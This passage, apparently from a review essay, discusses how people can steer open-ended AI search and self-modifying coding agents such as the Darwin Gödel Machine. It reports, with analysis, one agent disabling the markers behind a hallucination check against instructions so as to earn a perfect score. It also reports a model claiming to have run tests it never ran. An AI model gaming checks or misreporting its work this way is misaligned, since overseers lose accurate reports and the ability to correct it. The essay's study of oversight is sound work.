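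The second incident fits the argument better, because an inspection on the first day would have missed the instructions added later. The first was a memory fault that removed a safeguard, which could happen to an agent that never did anything new. Sheth and colleagues describe such agents as precursors of open-ended systems. Two incidents cannot show how often these failures occur.

They also argue that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. They illustrate this with OpenClaw's public collection of add-on skills, which grew to more than 5,400 while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. Safety fell behind in this case, but that doesn't show it always must, because a better automatic checker might make the same collection safer without slowing its growth.

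### A coding agent that rewrites itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a coding agent that edits its own program. The name refers to Schmidhuber's idea of a machine that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so this system makes a change and then tests it.

It starts with a single agent, a language model with code that lets it run commands and edit files. The model never changes. In each round, the program picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes an improvement, and writes it into a copy of its code. The program tests the new agent on 10 tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. Any agent that keeps this ability enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

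After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. The improvements included more precise editing tools and generating several solutions, then choosing the best. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have ended that line before it produced the best agent.

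The researchers decided what counted as better by choosing the tasks and writing the rules for picking parents and keeping agents. The agents could not edit the tasks or the rules. The rules produced variety by keeping weaker agents and favouring those with few offspring, but did not measure novelty directly.

### A perfect score from a disabled check

In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to use the same process to correct a fault. The language model sometimes wrote that it had run a test when it hadn't, and invented the results. Sakana AI, which helped build the system, reports in its article *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the agent could later read these results and conclude that its code worked.

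The researchers scored agents from 0 to 2 on avoiding this fault in three programming tasks. The check relied on markers that the agent's code recorded whenever a tool actually ran. One agent reached 1.67 through real improvements. Another removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, and reached a perfect 2 after only two changes because the check could no longer detect the fault.

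The agents could not change the code that calculated the score, and the researchers had hidden it from them. The researchers found that agents gamed the score more often when the code was visible, but give no figures. Hiding the code did not protect the score, because an agent could still change the records used to calculate it.

Reading the agents' changes exposed the trick. Going by the score alone, the researchers would have chosen the wrong agent, and a rule that favours high scorers would have given that agent more offspring. Disabling the check raised the score the system was supposed to raise, so the episode is not evidence that the system had acquired a new goal.

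In a successor system, described in *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also let agents rewrite the procedure that produces the changes. Agents still cannot change how the program evaluates them or, in the main experiments, how it chooses parents. The researchers say these restrictions make the experiments safer and more stable but limit how far the system can modify itself. They have already run preliminary tests in which agents improve the rule for choosing parents.

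### What people can adjust, and what it costs

Choosing the features is one of the best-supported ways for people to steer a search. The choice changes which solutions the search treats as different, and a poor one made most runs fail in Lehman and Stanley's hard maze. People don't have to write the features themselves. Ding and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both learned them from judgments of similarity. However, the search may discard any kind of variety that nobody thought to measure. Choosing features also does little to prevent harm, because a grid can sort dangerous designs by size and weight as easily as safe ones.

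A prompt is easier to change. In Zhang and colleagues' OMNI, adding one note to the prompt was enough to correct the model's mistake about synonyms. Human examples can also shift the subject of a curriculum, as they did in R-Few. But a badly worded prompt could nearly eliminate a useful stepping stone. Prompts also work more reliably on a fixed judge than on an agent that the system selects for high scores. The agent that removed the markers had been told not to, but ignoring that instruction raised its score.

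People could also correct the model of interestingness during a run. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a model of human preferences to guide the search, which would let the criterion follow people's changing wishes without anyone writing them into a prompt. The closest evidence in *Hyperagents* comes from agents that learned to predict which papers machine-learning conferences had accepted. In the median of five runs, the best agents agreed with 71% of the decisions on new papers, compared with 63% for an existing AI reviewer. In one run, a version began accepting 94% of papers, and the system noted the mistake and rewrote its criteria. However, the conference decisions were already complete, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people keep revising their judgments during a run. A judge trained this way may also reject the unusual work that past reviewers rejected.

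A veto lets people rule out some results altogether. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a test in which MAP-Elites must find good solutions for a list of wanted cells without ever finding one for a list of forbidden cells. In a simpler version, novelty search must discover as many robot behaviours as possible without ever testing a robot that hits a wall. They report no results for either test. These systems usually determine what a candidate does by running it, so vetoing a candidate in time requires predicting its behaviour.

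Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping a search within a set distance of behaviour already known to be safe. If the list of safe behaviours never grows, neither does the region the search can explore. If newly approved behaviours are added to the list, a hundred small steps could take the search far from anything people examined at the start. A veto can also block harmless discoveries that lie beyond a forbidden one. A ban on faces would have prevented Stanley from breeding a car from an alien face on Picbreeder.

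Periodic human review can catch problems that the other methods miss, including an agent that has disabled its own check. The Darwin Gödel Machine provides direct evidence of this, but only from cases the researchers noticed, so it doesn't show how many a reviewer would miss. Review slows discovery only slightly if people read the records while the search continues, and more if the search has to wait for them.

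People can manage to read the changes from 80 or 150 rounds, but a faster system could produce far more. *Hyperagents* warns that self-modifying systems may change faster than people can audit them. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that human supervisors make mistakes and can be manipulated. Sheth and colleagues propose having cheap automatic monitors check everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable or more expensive supervisors. They also propose limiting how much more complex each artifact may be than the last, which would help reviewers keep up by directly restricting novelty.

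Automated reviewers would themselves need to be good at judging what is interesting. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that nobody can yet reliably verify a system's own decisions about what to work on and what counts as better. It calls people the "verification layer of last resort".

### Whether to steer, and who should do it

Herrmann and Schmidhuber, by contrast, write that truly open-ended learning must be fully autonomous, with no people filtering the results, designing the curriculum or supplying artificial data. They start from this claim without testing it, but the concern behind it is reasonable. All these methods can exclude some candidates, and nobody can count the discoveries a search missed as a result. But Picbreeder's Skull shows that human choice does not always prevent discovery, and its main drawback in that case was that it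 slowed the search.

Some researchers consider unsteered search unsafe because of the same freedom that Herrmann and Schmidhuber want. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) argues that the ability to extend its own standards of evaluation would make a system both open-ended and hard to constrain. It concludes that builders have to include human oversight and limits on self-modification from the start. Some researchers hope that cooperative behaviour will emerge without such limits. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in a controlled experiment is not evidence of safety over a long, loosely constrained run.

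So far this case rests more on argument than on evidence, and it is stronger for systems that can do more harm. An agent with access to someone's email can do damage within minutes, unlike a website that shows a strange picture. Sheth and colleagues therefore accept freer exploration in art and games than in robotics or drug discovery. Steering can also cause harm, as with the "killer bees" that Ecoffet and colleagues mention, which resulted from an attempt to increase honey production.

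Appeals to human priorities also leave open whose priorities count. Hughes and colleagues want results that are valuable to individuals and to society, but the two can conflict. Who has influence depends on the method. Engineers usually choose the features, a few researchers write the prompt, and feedback comes from whoever agrees to give it.

Picbreeder's visitors did not need to agree, but only because they could ignore the results they disliked. A ban on a dangerous product has to apply to everyone, including those who think it harmless, so somebody needs the authority to impose it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, Zhang and colleagues call for a discussion across society about what counts as safe AI, but they don't say how to settle disagreements. Sheth and colleagues want governments to require audits of sufficiently capable systems and the public to have a say in whether to deploy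 them.

The same people may also change their minds because of the system. Sheth and colleagues warn that long exposure to a system's output could shift human values, so that people adapt to the machine instead of the reverse. A reviewer who has spent a year reading a system's theorems may have learned to appreciate good mathematics that others overlook, or may just be used to what the system produces. The reviewer would approve of the theorems in both cases, so it would help to ask someone who hasn't been reading them.
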